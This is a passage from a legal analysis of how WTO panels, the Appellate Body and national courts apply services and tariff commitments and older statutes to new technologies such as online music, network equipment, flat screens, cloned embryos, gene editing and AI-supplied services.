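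The Appellate Body never adopted the panel's sentence about means of delivery as its own. It did uphold the finding that a complete ban on a service the member has fully committed counts as a quantitative limit, in effect a quota of zero. This is important for internet services because governments often respond to unfamiliar ones by banning them, but the finding concerns what a commitment forbids, not which means of delivery it includes. Later panels may therefore follow the panel's sentence, which was never overturned, but they are not required to.

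The Appellate Body also narrowed the case. Antigua had attacked a general American "prohibition" made up of many laws, but the WTO appeal report confined the dispute to three federal statutes, among them the Wire Act, which stops betting businesses from taking bets over interstate and international wires. The Appellate Body threw out the panel's findings on eight states' laws because Antigua had never explained how they breached the GATS. It accepted that the three federal laws were necessary to protect public morals, which the GATS allows as a defence. The defence failed because the United States had not shown that it applied the same prohibition to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. The United States later withdrew the commitment instead of opening the market.

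### China's promise on sound recordings

Three years after losing the gambling case, the United States quoted the panel's sentence in its case against China. The change of sides is unsurprising, since the United States now wanted a broad reading of China's schedule of commitments.

China's entry for "Sound recording distribution services" listed "None", meaning no limitations, under modes 1 and 2. Under mode 3, China allowed foreign companies to distribute audiovisual products through joint ventures with Chinese partners, but kept the right to examine the content. From 2003, its ministries closed the online part of the market to foreign-invested companies. In one circular, they told local offices not to accept applications from these companies to run internet culture businesses, and a 2006 document on "network music" prohibited them from that business. Chinese-owned companies could apply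 for a licence. The United States requested consultations in April 2007, according to IP-Watch's *WTO Adopts Appellate Body Report on US China Film Distribution Dispute* (2010).

China did not answer the claim that these rules treated foreign-invested companies worse. It argued instead that it had made no commitment on online music, as the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) noted in its *U.S. First Oral Statement* (2008). The claim therefore depended on the meaning of "sound recording distribution services", the entry in China's services schedule.

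China's main argument was that nobody could have intended to commit a service that was not yet a commercial reality. It maintained that online music became an established business only after 2001 and that no legal framework for it existed when China negotiated its schedule. It cited a 2004 report by the recording industry's international federation that described 2003 as the breakthrough year. China also argued that "network music" was a separate service, not a new way of supplying the old one, and offered four criteria for telling services apart. The panel found that the criteria had no basis in the treaty's text and gave no clear answer even when China applied them.

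The American lawyers drew much of their evidence from China's own exhibits. The 2004 industry report also dated the online sale of MP3 singles and albums to 1998. A Sony Music executive whose testimony China had filed had worked on digital distribution since September 1996. In October 1995 a senior official of China's copyright administration took part in an international session on digital transmission and delivery systems. In early 2000 a Houston company formed a joint venture with the Chinese government to run an MP3 website. China had even filed a July 1998 WTO paper stating that the GATS makes "no distinction between the different technological means" of delivering a service.

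The panel accepted China's premise that evidence that a service was not technically possible or commercially practised when a member made its commitment might, in principle, help an interpreter under Article 32, particularly if the entry has no link to a detailed classification. But it found that by 1998 online distribution was technically possible and, to a limited extent, commercially practised. China had known this and was already considering rules for it. The panel also found that the lack of Chinese legislation was not decisive, because a country's commitments need not match its existing law, and in other sectors China had promised more than its law then allowed. The panel reached its result from the words and their context, so it found no need to rely on technological neutrality.

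The evidence settled the factual question in favour of the United States, but the premise the panel accepted could create problems in other cases. *Technological Change and the Timing of GATS Schedules* pointed out soon after the ruling that two members with identical entries could have different obligations. A founding member that wrote "sound recording distribution services" in 1994, before anyone sold music online, might not have to give online shops access, while China would have to because it joined seven years later.

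### The Appellate Body's reasoning

China appealed, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result in December 2009. Its report, *China* (2009), follows the order of the Vienna rules for interpreting treaties.

Dictionaries supported both sides on the ordinary meaning of the words. One defined "recording" as both something on which a person has recorded sound and the recorded sound itself. "Distribution" could refer to goods or to intangible things. The tribunal noted that the panel had not clearly explained why it preferred some definitions, but found no error because the panel had considered China's reading and kept testing it against the context.

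*Neighbouring entries.* The Appellate Body then looked at what stood around the four words:

- China's limitation under mode 3 refers to "audiovisual products, excluding motion pictures". A motion picture is content that someone can put on a disc or a reel, so the exclusion implies that "products" includes intangible things.
- The entry next to sound recordings is for "videos, including entertainment software", which suppliers can also transmit electronically. China argued that the plural "videos" must mean something countable, such as tapes. The tribunal answered that files are just as countable as tapes.
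- China's schedule has a separate sector for distribution services, which covers physical goods in general. If the recordings entry had been about discs alone, China would have had little need to place it among audiovisual services.

China replied to the last point that it had grouped audiovisual products together because of their content, whatever their form. This is plausible for a government that examines the content of recordings, and the Appellate Body conceded that the placement alone proved nothing.

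The Appellate Body also looked at the rest of the GATS. Article XXVIII(b) defines the supply of a service as including its "production, distribution, marketing, sale and delivery". Services are intangible, so under this definition intangible things can be distributed. The GATS also distinguishes four modes of supply but no further forms of delivery. The Appellate Body inferred that once a member has listed a sector and a mode, its commitment covers every way of supplying the service unless the member has written in a limitation. China had written no limitation about physical form. This conclusion is very close to the gambling panel's statement, but the Appellate Body based it on the structure of the treaty and did not mention technological neutrality.

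In arguing from the treaty's purpose, China relied on the preamble's principle of "progressive liberalization" and said that a tribunal should not widen an old commitment by using newer meanings. The Appellate Body replied that members already control the pace of liberalization by choosing which sectors and modes to list and what limits to attach. The principle is therefore no reason to read a commitment narrowly once a member has made it. The Appellate Body did not think the preamble helped the United States either, because none of its objectives gives specific guidance on this entry.

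The tribunal said the panel would have reached the same answer using the meanings of 2001, because "sound recording" could already refer to content and the GATS had provided for the distribution of services since 1995. It added, more generally, that the terms in China's schedule are "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time", and that members entered into their schedules for an indefinite period. The International Court of Justice had set out the same two conditions for "comercio" five months earlier. Interpreting each entry by the meanings at its own date would also give identically worded commitments different coverage depending on when a member joined, which would make them less predictable.

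Article 31 gave a clear answer, so the history of online music was not needed to interpret the commitment. The Appellate Body read the panel as having used that history only to reject China's claim that it could not have made such a commitment, and found no error in that. Finally, China invoked *in dubio mitius*, a maxim under which a tribunal chooses the reading that burdens a state least when a treaty's meaning is in doubt. The Appellate Body found no such doubt, so it did not decide whether the maxim applies in the WTO.

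### What the music ruling settled

The case is famous for its reasoning about generic terms, but the tribunal had already found that the 2001 meaning led to the same result. A government that wants to limit the ruling can therefore argue that evolutionary interpretation was unnecessary to the outcome. The tribunal's wording is also fairly modest. It wrote that what the terms "apply to" may change, not that their meaning may, and "sound recording" still means recorded sound, as it did in 2001.

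Peng's objection to the evidence about technology is a good one. A test based on what negotiators knew would give governments a reason to plead ignorance, and it would make panels rule on the history of start-up companies. A test based on whether the business existed avoids that problem, but someone has to decide how many customers make a service a "commercial reality". In this case the two sides took different dates, 1998 and 2003, from the same industry report.

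Anuradha defends the historical approach, under which nobody can presume that a commitment covers a manner of delivering a service if the technology for it did not exist when the member made the commitment. Anuradha argues that any other rule would upend a system in which members list only what they choose to open, and would make governments more cautious about future commitments. The panel's remark about feasibility supports this position, and the Appellate Body never rejected it. But the remark is hard to reconcile with the argument about identical entries. It would be odd for China to have broader obligations than a founding member under the same four words when the treaty's schedules are meant to express the members' common intention.

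In USTR's *U.S. Appellee Submission* (2009), the United States gave a further reason not to let the dictionary of the day fix a commitment's scope. A 2002 dictionary still defined a video as a film on videotape, although DVDs had overtaken tape by then. Under that definition, a promise made in 2002 to open the distribution of "videos" would have excluded the main product on sale. The example is persuasive about discs and tapes, but less so about services that nobody had thought of, which a dictionary may omit because they did not yet exist.

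### A broadly worded entry: electronic payments

In 2012 a panel applied the same methods to card payment networks, in a dispute that Anuradha's study lists as China–Electronic Payment Services. When a shopper pays by card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the request for approval between the banks and works out what each bank owes. China's commitments covered "all payment and money transmission services, including credit, charge and debit cards". China argued that the networks were doing clearing and settlement, which belonged in a category it had not opened.

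The panel disagreed. It read "all" as a sign that China meant to include the whole range of payment services, and reasoned that the network's work is part of the service, even though the entry does not name it, because a card payment cannot take place without the network. It also accepted that several activities sold together can be classified as one service. This reasoning did not depend on any word having changed its meaning. Despite the broad wording in the sector column, China had left market access unbound for these services under mode 1. A foreign network could therefore rely on the commitment if it established itself in China, but had no right to market access from abroad.

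### AI services under commitments from the 1990s

AI companies now sell translation, contract review and medical advice to customers in other countries. In 1994, governments scheduled legal, medical and translation services, often with a number from the UN classification, but not "artificial intelligence". Suppose a founding member wrote "None" for market access and national treatment under mode 1 in all three sectors, and a foreign company now offers that member's citizens an AI system that does the work. Each ruling raises a different question about this case.

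Whether the gambling panel's sentence covers AI depends on whether AI is a "means of delivery". Mail, telephone and the internet carry a service that a person has already produced, while an AI system produces the advice itself. A government could argue that this makes it a new service. But the GATS defines supply to include production, and the July 1999 report refers to the technological means of supplying a service, which is wider than delivery. In law, the supplier is the company, and the AI system is its equipment, as accounting software is for an accountant. The text therefore favours reading existing commitments to cover services supplied by AI, though the delegations in 1999 were discussing websites, not machines that give advice.

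The music panel's historical test would treat translation differently from legal and medical services. Machine translation was already in use in 1994, and European Commission staff had worked with it since the 1970s. Programs that diagnosed illness existed in research laboratories, but few doctors used them, and no program could draft a usable contract from a plain request. A translation commitment from 1994 would therefore include AI translation, while legal and medical commitments from the same year might not cover AI services. Two countries joined the WTO in 2024, when chatbots were already answering legal and medical questions for millions of people. If either had made commitments in the same words, the historical test would give it broader obligations than a founding member.

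The Appellate Body's approach avoids that result, because "legal services" covers an open class of activity in a treaty of indefinite duration. The classification number may still matter. The UN classification describes translation by its result, a text in another language, which fits a machine's output as easily as a person's. Its description of general medical services, however, refers to prevention, diagnosis and treatment by doctors of medicine. A commitment tied to that description specifies who does the work, so its plain words do not cover a system that diagnoses patients without a doctor, even if the heading "medical services" looks generic. A company whose doctors check each diagnosis would have a much stronger claim to be covered.

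General-purpose AI systems are also hard to classify because one subscription may cover a translation, a question about a lease and a worry about a rash. The categories in the W/120 list are mutually exclusive, so each service belongs in only one. Members already disagree about simpler cases, such as Anuradha's questions of whether cloud computing is a computer or telecommunications service and whether Uber supplies transport or business services. An AI company will prefer "computer and related services" wherever the importing country has opened that sector more fully than law or medicine. In 2014 Australia proposed classifying new services by their end use, which would place advice on a lease under legal services whether a person or software wrote it. The payments ruling could support the company if a panel saw the subscription as one package, or the regulator if a panel asked which activity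 the customer was paying for. End use seems the better guide, because otherwise any profession could avoid being classified in its own sector by supplying its work through software.

Even where a commitment includes an AI service, it does not give the supplier a right to practise. GATS members can still require licences, set qualifications and defend measures that are necessary to protect health, but they can no longer impose quotas or discriminate. After the gambling rulings, a flat ban on AI legal advice looks risky for a member that wrote "None" under mode 1, because a panel could treat the ban as a quota of zero on one means of supply. A rule that a qualified lawyer must sign the advice, whether the supplier is local or foreign, looks more like a qualification requirement and would be much easier to defend. A panel would also have to decide whether advice from a machine and advice from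 a lawyer are "like" services, since national treatment applies only to like services. Members discussed that question for online services in 1999 and concluded that tribunals would have to answer it case by case.

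## Tariff commitments and products that gain new functions

A services schedule usually names an activity in a few words, while a goods schedule divides all traded goods into thousands of numbered lines, each with a maximum duty. Customs officers have to assign each shipment to one of these lines, so adding a feature to a product can move it to a line with a higher duty even though no government has raised a rate.

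### How customs officers classify a machine

Most countries build their tariffs on the Harmonized System, a common list of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains. Heading 84.71 covers computers, which the list calls "automatic data processing machines", and heading 85.28 covers television receivers. An officer who has to classify a machine works through rules in a fixed order:

1. Read the headings and the legal notes attached to them. If only one heading fits, stop.
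2. If the machine does several things, use the heading for its principal function.
3. If it has no principal function, prefer the heading with the most specific description.
4. If the descriptions are equally specific, use the heading for the component that gives the goods their essential character.
5. If that fails too, use whichever of the remaining headings comes last in numerical order.

The last rule is arbitrary, but every officer who applies it gets the same answer.

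The WTO panel report *European Communities* (1998) reprints a 1996 ruling in which a London tribunal worked through this list to the end. International Computers Limited (ICL) had imported the PCTV, a personal computer and a colour television in one case with one screen. The duty was 4.4 per cent on computers and 14 per cent on televisions. The PCTV's import value was $1,500, so the duty would be either $66 or $210. The television circuit board inside it was worth $120, less than the $144 it added to the duty.

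ICL argued that the PCTV was principally a computer. Shops displayed it among the computers, and an engineering professor testified that the difference between watching television and using a computer was "staggering". The tribunal found much of this evidence too subjective, because customs officers need features they can verify at the border. It looked at what the machine does rather than how buyers mostly use it, and found that the PCTV had no principal function because it worked equally well as a television and as a computer. The tribunal doubted that the essential-character test suited such a machine, and found that in any case neither half gave the PCTV its essential character. It therefore classified the PCTV as a television, because when the other tests don't decide, the later heading applies, and 85.28 comes after 84.71, the heading for computers.

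### Network equipment and multimedia computers

The United States thought that decisions like this one broke the EU's promises. In the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO, the EU had agreed to cut its duty on computers from 4.9 per cent to 2.5 per cent or zero, depending on the product. It generally kept higher duties on telecommunications apparatus, and it left the 14 per cent duty on colour televisions unchanged.

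Local area network (LAN) equipment connects the computers in a building. It includes the adapter cards that fit inside the computers and the hubs and routers that pass data between them. The tariff did not mention LAN equipment, which could fall under heading 84.71 because it processes data, or under heading 85.17, for "line telephony or line telegraphy", because it carries messages over a wire.

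Customs authorities in the EU disagreed about how to classify LAN equipment. Germany treated it as telecommunications apparatus as early as 1989, while Ireland and the United Kingdom generally treated it as computer equipment. In April 1994 British customs reclassified it as telecommunications apparatus, reasoning that apparatus which accepts data and sends it elsewhere is transmitting data, and that the telecommunications heading was the more specific of the two. Ireland followed a year later, and in May 1995 a European Commission regulation put network cards under telecommunications throughout the EU.

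| Product | Duty as a computer | Duty under the heading customs chose |
|---|---|---|
| LAN equipment | 4.9% | 7.5% (telecommunications apparatus) |
| PCTV | 4.4% | 14% (television receiver) |
| Multimedia computers, according to the US complaint | 3.5% | 14% |

The computer rates in the table differ because the EU was reducing them in yearly steps.

The United States took the matter to the WTO in 1996. The panel found that the wording of the EU's schedule did not settle where LAN equipment belonged, so it asked what the United States had been entitled to expect. Four leading American exporters had written that during the negotiations Ireland and the United Kingdom, their main European markets, treated all their LAN equipment as computer equipment. The panel held that this gave the United States a "legitimate expectation" that the treatment would continue, and that the EU should have written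 any different treatment into its schedule.

For the last point, the panel relied on a 1956 dispute about gramophone records. Greece had promised to limit its duty on records, but then charged 70 per cent, including a surtax, on long-playing ones. It argued that these were a new product because they had not existed when it made the promise, held up to five times as much music, and were lighter and made of a different material. A group of experts rejected the argument because Greece had not qualified the words "gramophone record".

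The United States lost its claim about multimedia computers. The panel thought they could be described equally well as computers that receive television signals or as televisions that also compute. The United States had produced no evidence of how European customs officers treated them during the negotiations, so the panel found no expectation about their tariff treatment to protect.

### Why the Appellate Body rejected "legitimate expectations"

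The EU appealed on the network equipment, and in June 1998 the Appellate Body reversed the panel in a report also titled *European Communities* (1998). The Appellate Body found that the panel had borrowed the idea of expectations from a different type of complaint, in which a government breaks no rule but still deprives a trading partner of a benefit. When a government is accused of breaking a commitment, a tribunal must establish what the commitment means.

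The Appellate Body also thought the panel's method would make tariffs less predictable, although the panel had adopted it to make them more predictable. The EU had pointed out that a WTO member owes the same tariff treatment to all the others, so if expectations counted, it would have to find out what each of them expected, and the answers might conflict. In the Appellate Body's view, the Vienna rules are meant to find the parties' common intention, which one side's "subjective and unilaterally determined" expectations cannot establish.

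The Appellate Body rejected the view that the importing country alone has to make a commitment clear. Both sides make concessions in tariff negotiations, and exporting countries have to make sure that the text protects what they bargained for. Governments had from 15 February to 25 March 1994 to check each other's draft schedules. The Appellate Body also distinguished the 1956 dispute. In that case, nobody doubted that a long-playing record was a gramophone record, and Greece wanted an exception that it had never written down. LAN equipment, however, might belong under either of two headings, so a missing qualification proved nothing.

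The Appellate Body then listed what the panel should have considered:

- The Harmonized System and its explanatory notes, because governments had negotiated in its terms.
- The EU's own law on classification at the time.
- The practice of both sides, including the United States, which had itself classified LAN equipment as telecommunications apparatus until 1992.
- Decisions of the World Customs Organization. In April 1997 one of its committees had classified some LAN equipment as computer equipment.

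Past practice can help an interpreter only if it is consistent, and the panel's own findings on Germany, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom showed that European practice was inconsistent.

The Appellate Body never decided which heading was right. Its objection to the panel's method is convincing, because one party's belief about what was promised is not a treaty term. But the method it prescribed works best for products with a settled classification history, which new products lack. The 1997 decision might have helped the United States, but the EU objected that it could not show how anyone had classified the equipment in 1993 and 1994. The Appellate Body said only that such decisions "may be relevant". The judges in the San Juan River case were similarly divided over whether a treaty term keeps the meaning it had when the treaty was made.

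### One agreement, two lists

By then governments had dealt with part of the problem by negotiating. In December 1996 a group of WTO members promised in the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) to remove their duties on a range of computer, telecommunications and related products, in steps from 1997 to 2000. Each participant wrote the promise into its own goods schedule, so it became a commitment to all WTO members.

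The drafters defined the products in two ways. Attachment A lists codes from the 1996 edition of the Harmonized System. Attachment B describes products in words, and participants must exempt those products from duty "whether or not they are included in Attachment A". In the EU's schedule, a note above the descriptions applies the commitment "wherever the product is classified". Attachment B includes LAN equipment, so the duty on a network card no longer depends on whether it is classified as a computer or a telephone part.

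A code list is easy to administer because customs officers already use the codes, but it makes coverage depend on all the classification rules. If a machine gains a second function, the principal-function rule or the last-in-order rule can move it to a code that is not on the list. The codes also change when the World Customs Organization revises its system. A description in words avoids both problems, but only as long as it still fits the product.

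In 2008 the United States, Japan and Taiwan complained that the EU was charging duty on three products that the agreement had made duty-free. US officials put world trade in the three at $44 billion in 2009, according to the International Business Times' *WTO raps EU tariffs on technology goods*. The EU argued that added functions had turned some of them into consumer goods, as AJOT's *EU loses in WTO information technology row* reports. In August 2010 a WTO panel ruled against the EU on all three products (*Tariff Treatment of Certain Information Technology Products*).

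### Flat panel displays

Attachment B covers "flat panel display devices", including liquid crystal (LCD), plasma "and other technologies", when they are "for products falling within this agreement", which include computers. A separate code for computer input and output units was also duty-free.

Under the EU's tariff and its explanatory notes, an LCD or plasma screen qualified as a computer monitor only if it could not connect to sources other than a computer. The EU charged 14 per cent duty on screens that could, as it did on televisions. This affected many new screens because they had a digital socket called DVI, which could also take a signal from a video player.

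Much of the argument was about the word "for". The EU wanted the panel to read it as "only" or "mainly" for computers, and protested that it was using those words as "interpretative tools", not adding them to the text. The panel changed "add" to "read in" in its report, but still concluded that the EU's position depended on words the drafters had not written. The drafters had used such words in the entry for network equipment, which the panel also considered and which refers to products for use "solely or principally" in connecting computers. A monitor designed for use with a computer therefore stayed within the description even if its owner could also plug in a video player.

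The panel did not extend the entry to televisions. The three complainants had never claimed that all flat televisions qualified, and the panel declined their request to leave open the possibility that some did.

The EU had also suspended the duty for some monitors. The panel accepted that these monitors were not charged too much duty, but still found that the EU was treating them less favourably than it had promised. A suspension gives traders less security than a commitment, which a government cannot simply withdraw, because the government can let the suspension lapse.

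### Set-top boxes

A set-top box connects to a television. The agreement's description of these boxes is much more technical than its description of displays. It covers "set top boxes which have a communication function", which it describes as a "microprocessor-based device incorporating a modem for gaining access to the Internet" that also has "a function of interactive information exchange".

Modems had been the usual way to get online at home in 1996. They convert a computer's data into a signal that a telephone or cable line can carry, and convert it back at the other end. Ten years later many boxes used Ethernet cables, Wi-Fi or ISDN, a digital telephone service. The EU's explanatory notes accepted that these devices "perform a similar function", but said that they did not modulate or demodulate signals and so were not modems. Boxes that used them paid 14 per cent. (For Wi-Fi this is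 doubtful even as engineering, since a Wi-Fi radio modulates a carrier wave.)

The complainants replied that any device that converts between digital and analogue signals is a modem. As Peng reports, the EU answered that televisions and MP3 players would then be modems too. That objection is fair, but the complainants did not need so broad a definition. The entry gives the modem's function as "gaining access to the Internet", and an Ethernet port performs that function while a television's signal converter does not.

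The panel read the entry broadly and found that it covered the disputed boxes. It also considered boxes with extra features, such as a hard drive for recording programmes. The EU relied on papers from the negotiations, including a fax that Japan's trade ministry had sent on 23 October 1996. The panel noted that a paper of 18 October referred to set-top boxes broadly, and that no discussion in these documents focused on hard drives, recording or additional functions. It concluded that the EU had not shown why the papers should narrow the meaning of the text.

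The two lists are applied differently. The panel's draft described the "essential character" of a set-top box. The complainants asked the panel to remove the phrase because it belongs to the Harmonized System's rules, which have no role in applying an Attachment B description, and the panel did so. The claim based on that description succeeded, but the United States' claim that specific tariff codes also covered the boxes failed because the panel found that the United States had not adequately explained how they did.

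### Multifunction printers

No description in Attachment B covered office machines that print, scan, copy and fax, so the complainants had to rely on tariff codes. Computer input and output units were duty-free under subheading 8471 60. Photocopiers fell under subheading 9009 12, which the agreement did not cover, and were subject to a 6 per cent duty.

The EU relied on the copying function. It argued that these machines were several devices in one housing rather than improved printers, and noted that manufacturers such as Ricoh and Canon described their ranges as "copier-based". It also argued that digital copying was still photocopying, even though the machine first turned the page into data. The EU had held this view since at least 1995, when the regulation on network cards also classified a copier made up of a scanner, an image processor and a laser printer as photocopying apparatus.

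The panel ruled against the 6 per cent duty and did not accept that the ability to copy put the disputed machines in the photocopier line. The wording of that line gives this result some support, because it covers only the indirect process, in which a machine reproduces "the original image" on the copy through an intermediate, such as a drum. An old photocopier of this kind uses light to project the page onto the drum, whereas a multifunction machine stores the page as data and prints it just as it prints a letter sent from a computer.

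Even so, the codes were a less secure basis than a description would have been. A computer unit had to be of a kind used "solely or principally" with a computer, and the entry for displays has no such condition. The EU could therefore argue about how people use each machine, and a copier with a rarely used printer port might well have failed the test.

### Why the agreement's purpose did not decide the scope

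The complainants could make a simpler argument from the ITA's purpose. Its preamble states the aim "to achieve maximum freedom of world trade in information technology products", and its first paragraph calls for trade regimes to "evolve in a manner that enhances market access". A tribunal that accepted this purpose could resolve any doubt about a new product in favour of free trade. Susan Schwab, then the US Trade Representative, argued that very few products would still qualify if the agreement covered only the technology of 1996.

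The panel would not use the ITA's aims in this way. Only some WTO members had joined the ITA, but the tariff commitments were now in the EU's schedule, which is part of a treaty among all WTO members. Under the Vienna rules, the panel therefore looked to the purpose of the WTO agreements as a whole, which is to make reciprocal concessions secure and predictable. It still used the ITA as context for the words the EU had copied from it.

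This was sensible, and Peng agrees with it. The aim of maximum freedom has no clear limit. Almost every appliance now contains a computer, so a tribunal that followed that aim could have made televisions duty-free. The ITA also has a clause for reviewing its product list as technology develops, which participants eventually used to expand the list in 2015. The EU argued that this clause meant new products had to wait for a review. But the clause is about adding products, and does not show that a product already covered by the list's wording loses its place when it improves.

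The objectives of security and predictability also weakened the EU's case. Peng reports that the panel concluded they require a concession to cover products that fit its wording, even if those products did not exist in that form when the government made the concession. The experts of 1956 had applied much the same rule to long-playing records.

### Peng's complaint about technology

The EU had also argued that the multifunctional LCD monitor did not exist when governments negotiated the ITA, and that it was a new product that had grown out of the computing and consumer electronics industries. The panel replied that it was "neither desirable nor possible" to decide in the abstract how far the state of technology matters. Because the terms of the concessions were broad, the panel did not need to consider what technology existed in 1996, including whether engineers developed the DVI socket only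 after the agreement.

The panel then remarked that multifunctionality "was not unknown at the time of the negotiations", and cited evidence that the negotiators had known about a wide range of display technologies. Peng finds this unsatisfying because the panel had just held that such evidence was unnecessary, and it never explained when the evidence would become necessary. A government in a later dispute can still argue that its negotiators had never heard of the product. Peng wants the panel to have explained how interpreters should deal with "technological development" and "product evolution".

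The complaint is fair about the panel's remark, which gives future defendants a reason to search old trade magazines for evidence of what was known at the time. It is less persuasive about the ruling as a whole, because the principle that a new product qualifies if it fits the wording answers much of Peng's question in general terms, regardless of what anyone knew. The European Commission said the ruling set no general principles, but the EU did not appeal, and in October 2010 it said it would comply.

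The panel's principle does little to extend a narrowly worded commitment to new products. The set-top boxes qualified because the negotiators had written "modem" and stated its purpose. If they had written "telephone modem", a box with an Ethernet port would not have qualified, even though it served the same purpose.

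## Courts and agencies applying older statutes to new technology

Most AI rules are domestic statutes or EU regulations, so national courts, government agencies and the EU's Court of Justice will usually interpret them, rather than WTO panels. Unlike a trade tribunal, a criminal court that reads an old definition broadly may send someone to prison for conduct that looked legal. But a legislature that dislikes a domestic ruling can overturn it by an ordinary vote, without the consent of any other government.

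### Lord Wilberforce's test

In 1967 the British Parliament legalised abortion on several conditions, including that the pregnancy "is terminated by a registered medical practitioner". Most abortions were then surgical, but during the 1970s hospitals adopted another method for later pregnancies. A doctor inserted a catheter, and a nurse attached a drip that supplied a drug to bring on labour. The treatment could take more than a day, and the doctor was often elsewhere. The health department told hospitals that this was lawful as long as a doctor started the treatment and stayed responsible for it. The Royal College of Nursing, whose members risked prosecution under an 1861 Act if the department was wrong, asked the courts to decide.

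The Court of Appeal sided with the nurses, but in December 1980 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reversed that decision by three votes to two. That same week, the health secretary told Parliament that he was reinstating the advice (Hansard, *Medical Termination of Pregnancy Nursing*, 1980).

The majority in *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v Department of Health* read "terminated" as covering the whole course of treatment, which a doctor directs even if a nurse does much of the work. One judge in the majority pointed out that the treatment fails in one or two per cent of cases. If the word meant only the miscarriage itself, anyone who took part in a failed treatment would be guilty under the 1861 Act, because the 1967 Act would not protect them.

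Lord Wilberforce dissented, and his dissent contains the test that English courts now use for facts Parliament did not foresee:

- The court starts from the state of affairs that Parliament knew about when it passed the Act.
- New facts may come within the Act if they belong to the same genus, or general kind, as the facts it addressed.
- They may also come within it if the Act has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil.
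- The court should hesitate if the wording is strict or the Act is meant to be restrictive, and hesitate more if the new thing differs "in kind or dimension" from the old.
- The court may not fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done.

Wilberforce concluded that the Act did not cover the nurses' work, because Parliament had made a narrow exception to a serious crime and had required a doctor to carry out the procedure.

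His genus works much like the generic term in the International Court of Justice's presumption about treaty words whose meaning changes over time. The purpose ground has no counterpart in that presumption, though the Iron Rhine arbitrators reasoned similarly. The majority needed neither ground because they thought the 1967 wording already described what the doctors and nurses were doing.

### Embryos without fertilisation

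The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create a human embryo outside the body without a licence. It defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Cell nuclear replacement, the method that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, involves no fertilisation. A scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell and stimulates the egg until it begins to divide.

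Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the product was not an embryo under the Act and that the regulator therefore had no power to license the research. If he was right, anyone could clone human embryos without a licence. In November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, holding that the Act required fertilisation and that a cloned cell had not undergone it.

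An Italian fertility doctor was then announcing plans to clone a baby, and the government did not wait for its appeal to be heard. Within nineteen days of the judgment, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". The Act did not cover research, so laboratories could still, in theory, make cloned embryos without a licence until the Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002.

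The House of Lords upheld the Court of Appeal in March 2003, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Lord Bingham adopted Wilberforce's test. He reasoned that Parliament had set out to regulate live human embryos, and that the reference to fertilisation only marked the point from which the law protected them. He saw an embryo made by cell nuclear replacement as the same kind of organism, and thought leaving it unregulated would defeat the Act's purpose. Lord Steyn added that courts should generally treat statutes as "always speaking", applying them to present-day conditions unless Parliament was dealing with a particular problem of its time.

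Bingham also gave the example of an old Act about dogs, which can never apply to cats but can apply to animals that people did not regard as dogs when Parliament passed it and do now. Counting motorcycles as vehicles is a similar extension. The embryo case was more demanding because the judges had to treat some words in the definition as no part of what makes something an embryo.

Bingham justified this partly by saying that Parliament could not have meant to exclude embryos made without fertilisation, since it did not know they were possible. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, published by the genetics charity Progress Educational Trust, called this claim "complete rubbish". The official inquiry that led to the Act had described nuclear replacement in 1984, and scientists had already cloned some mammals by 1990. The critic inferred that Parliament had chosen fertilisation deliberately. The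 critic's view of the history is stronger than Bingham's, although cloning from an adult body cell was still unknown. The inference is weaker, because Parliament wanted to control embryo research and had no evident reason to leave only cloned embryos unregulated. As in the dispute over China's music commitment, the ruling would have been safer without the claim about what the drafters knew. Parliament removed the words about completed fertilisation from the definition in 2008.

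Wilberforce's warning against filling gaps still applies. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that an AI system could not be named as the "inventor" in a patent application, because the word means a natural person in the Patents Act 1977. Stephen Thaler, who had filed the applications, said that his machine had made the inventions by itself. The judges left to others the separate question of whether the law should protect such inventions.

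### Gene-edited plants and an exemption with a date

The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) requires a risk assessment and authorisation before anyone releases a GMO into the environment. It defines a GMO by technique, as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. An annex exempts organisms produced by mutagenesis, which means deliberately causing mutations. By 2001, plant breeders had for decades been exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and keeping the few useful mutants.

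By the 2010s scientists could change a plant's DNA at a chosen point with tools such as CRISPR, often without inserting any foreign gene. This too is mutagenesis in the dictionary sense. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups objected to France's exemption for all forms of mutagenesis. The French court asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive meant. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, saw no reason to limit "mutagenesis" to the methods known in 2001.

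In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, ruling that organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs and that the exemption protects only techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record (*Judgment of the Court*, 2018). This condition is not in the annex. The Court took it from a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede an EU law's binding articles, and from the directive's precautionary aim of protecting health and the environment. Techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 therefore had to go through authorisation.

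"Mutagenesis" looks as generic as "comercio", and the directive has no end date, so under the test from the San Juan River case the exemption could have expanded to cover newer techniques. The Court instead let the definition of a GMO cover new techniques but limited the exemption to roughly the methods in established use in 2001. This is a reasonable way to read the two provisions together in a precautionary law, since an exemption based on experience cannot sensibly include methods nobody has experience of.

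The result is harder to defend when one looks at the plants, because radiation and CRISPR can produce the same mutation. A laboratory test can find the mutation but cannot always show how it arose. The rule therefore treats identical plants differently. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who had grown a gene-edited cabbage two years earlier, told *Nature* after the ruling: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes him alongside scientists who called the decision "catastrophic" and "absurd". The rule uses the breeding technique as a proxy for risk, but this also overlooks the many unplanned mutations caused by radiation, which no regulator has to examine.

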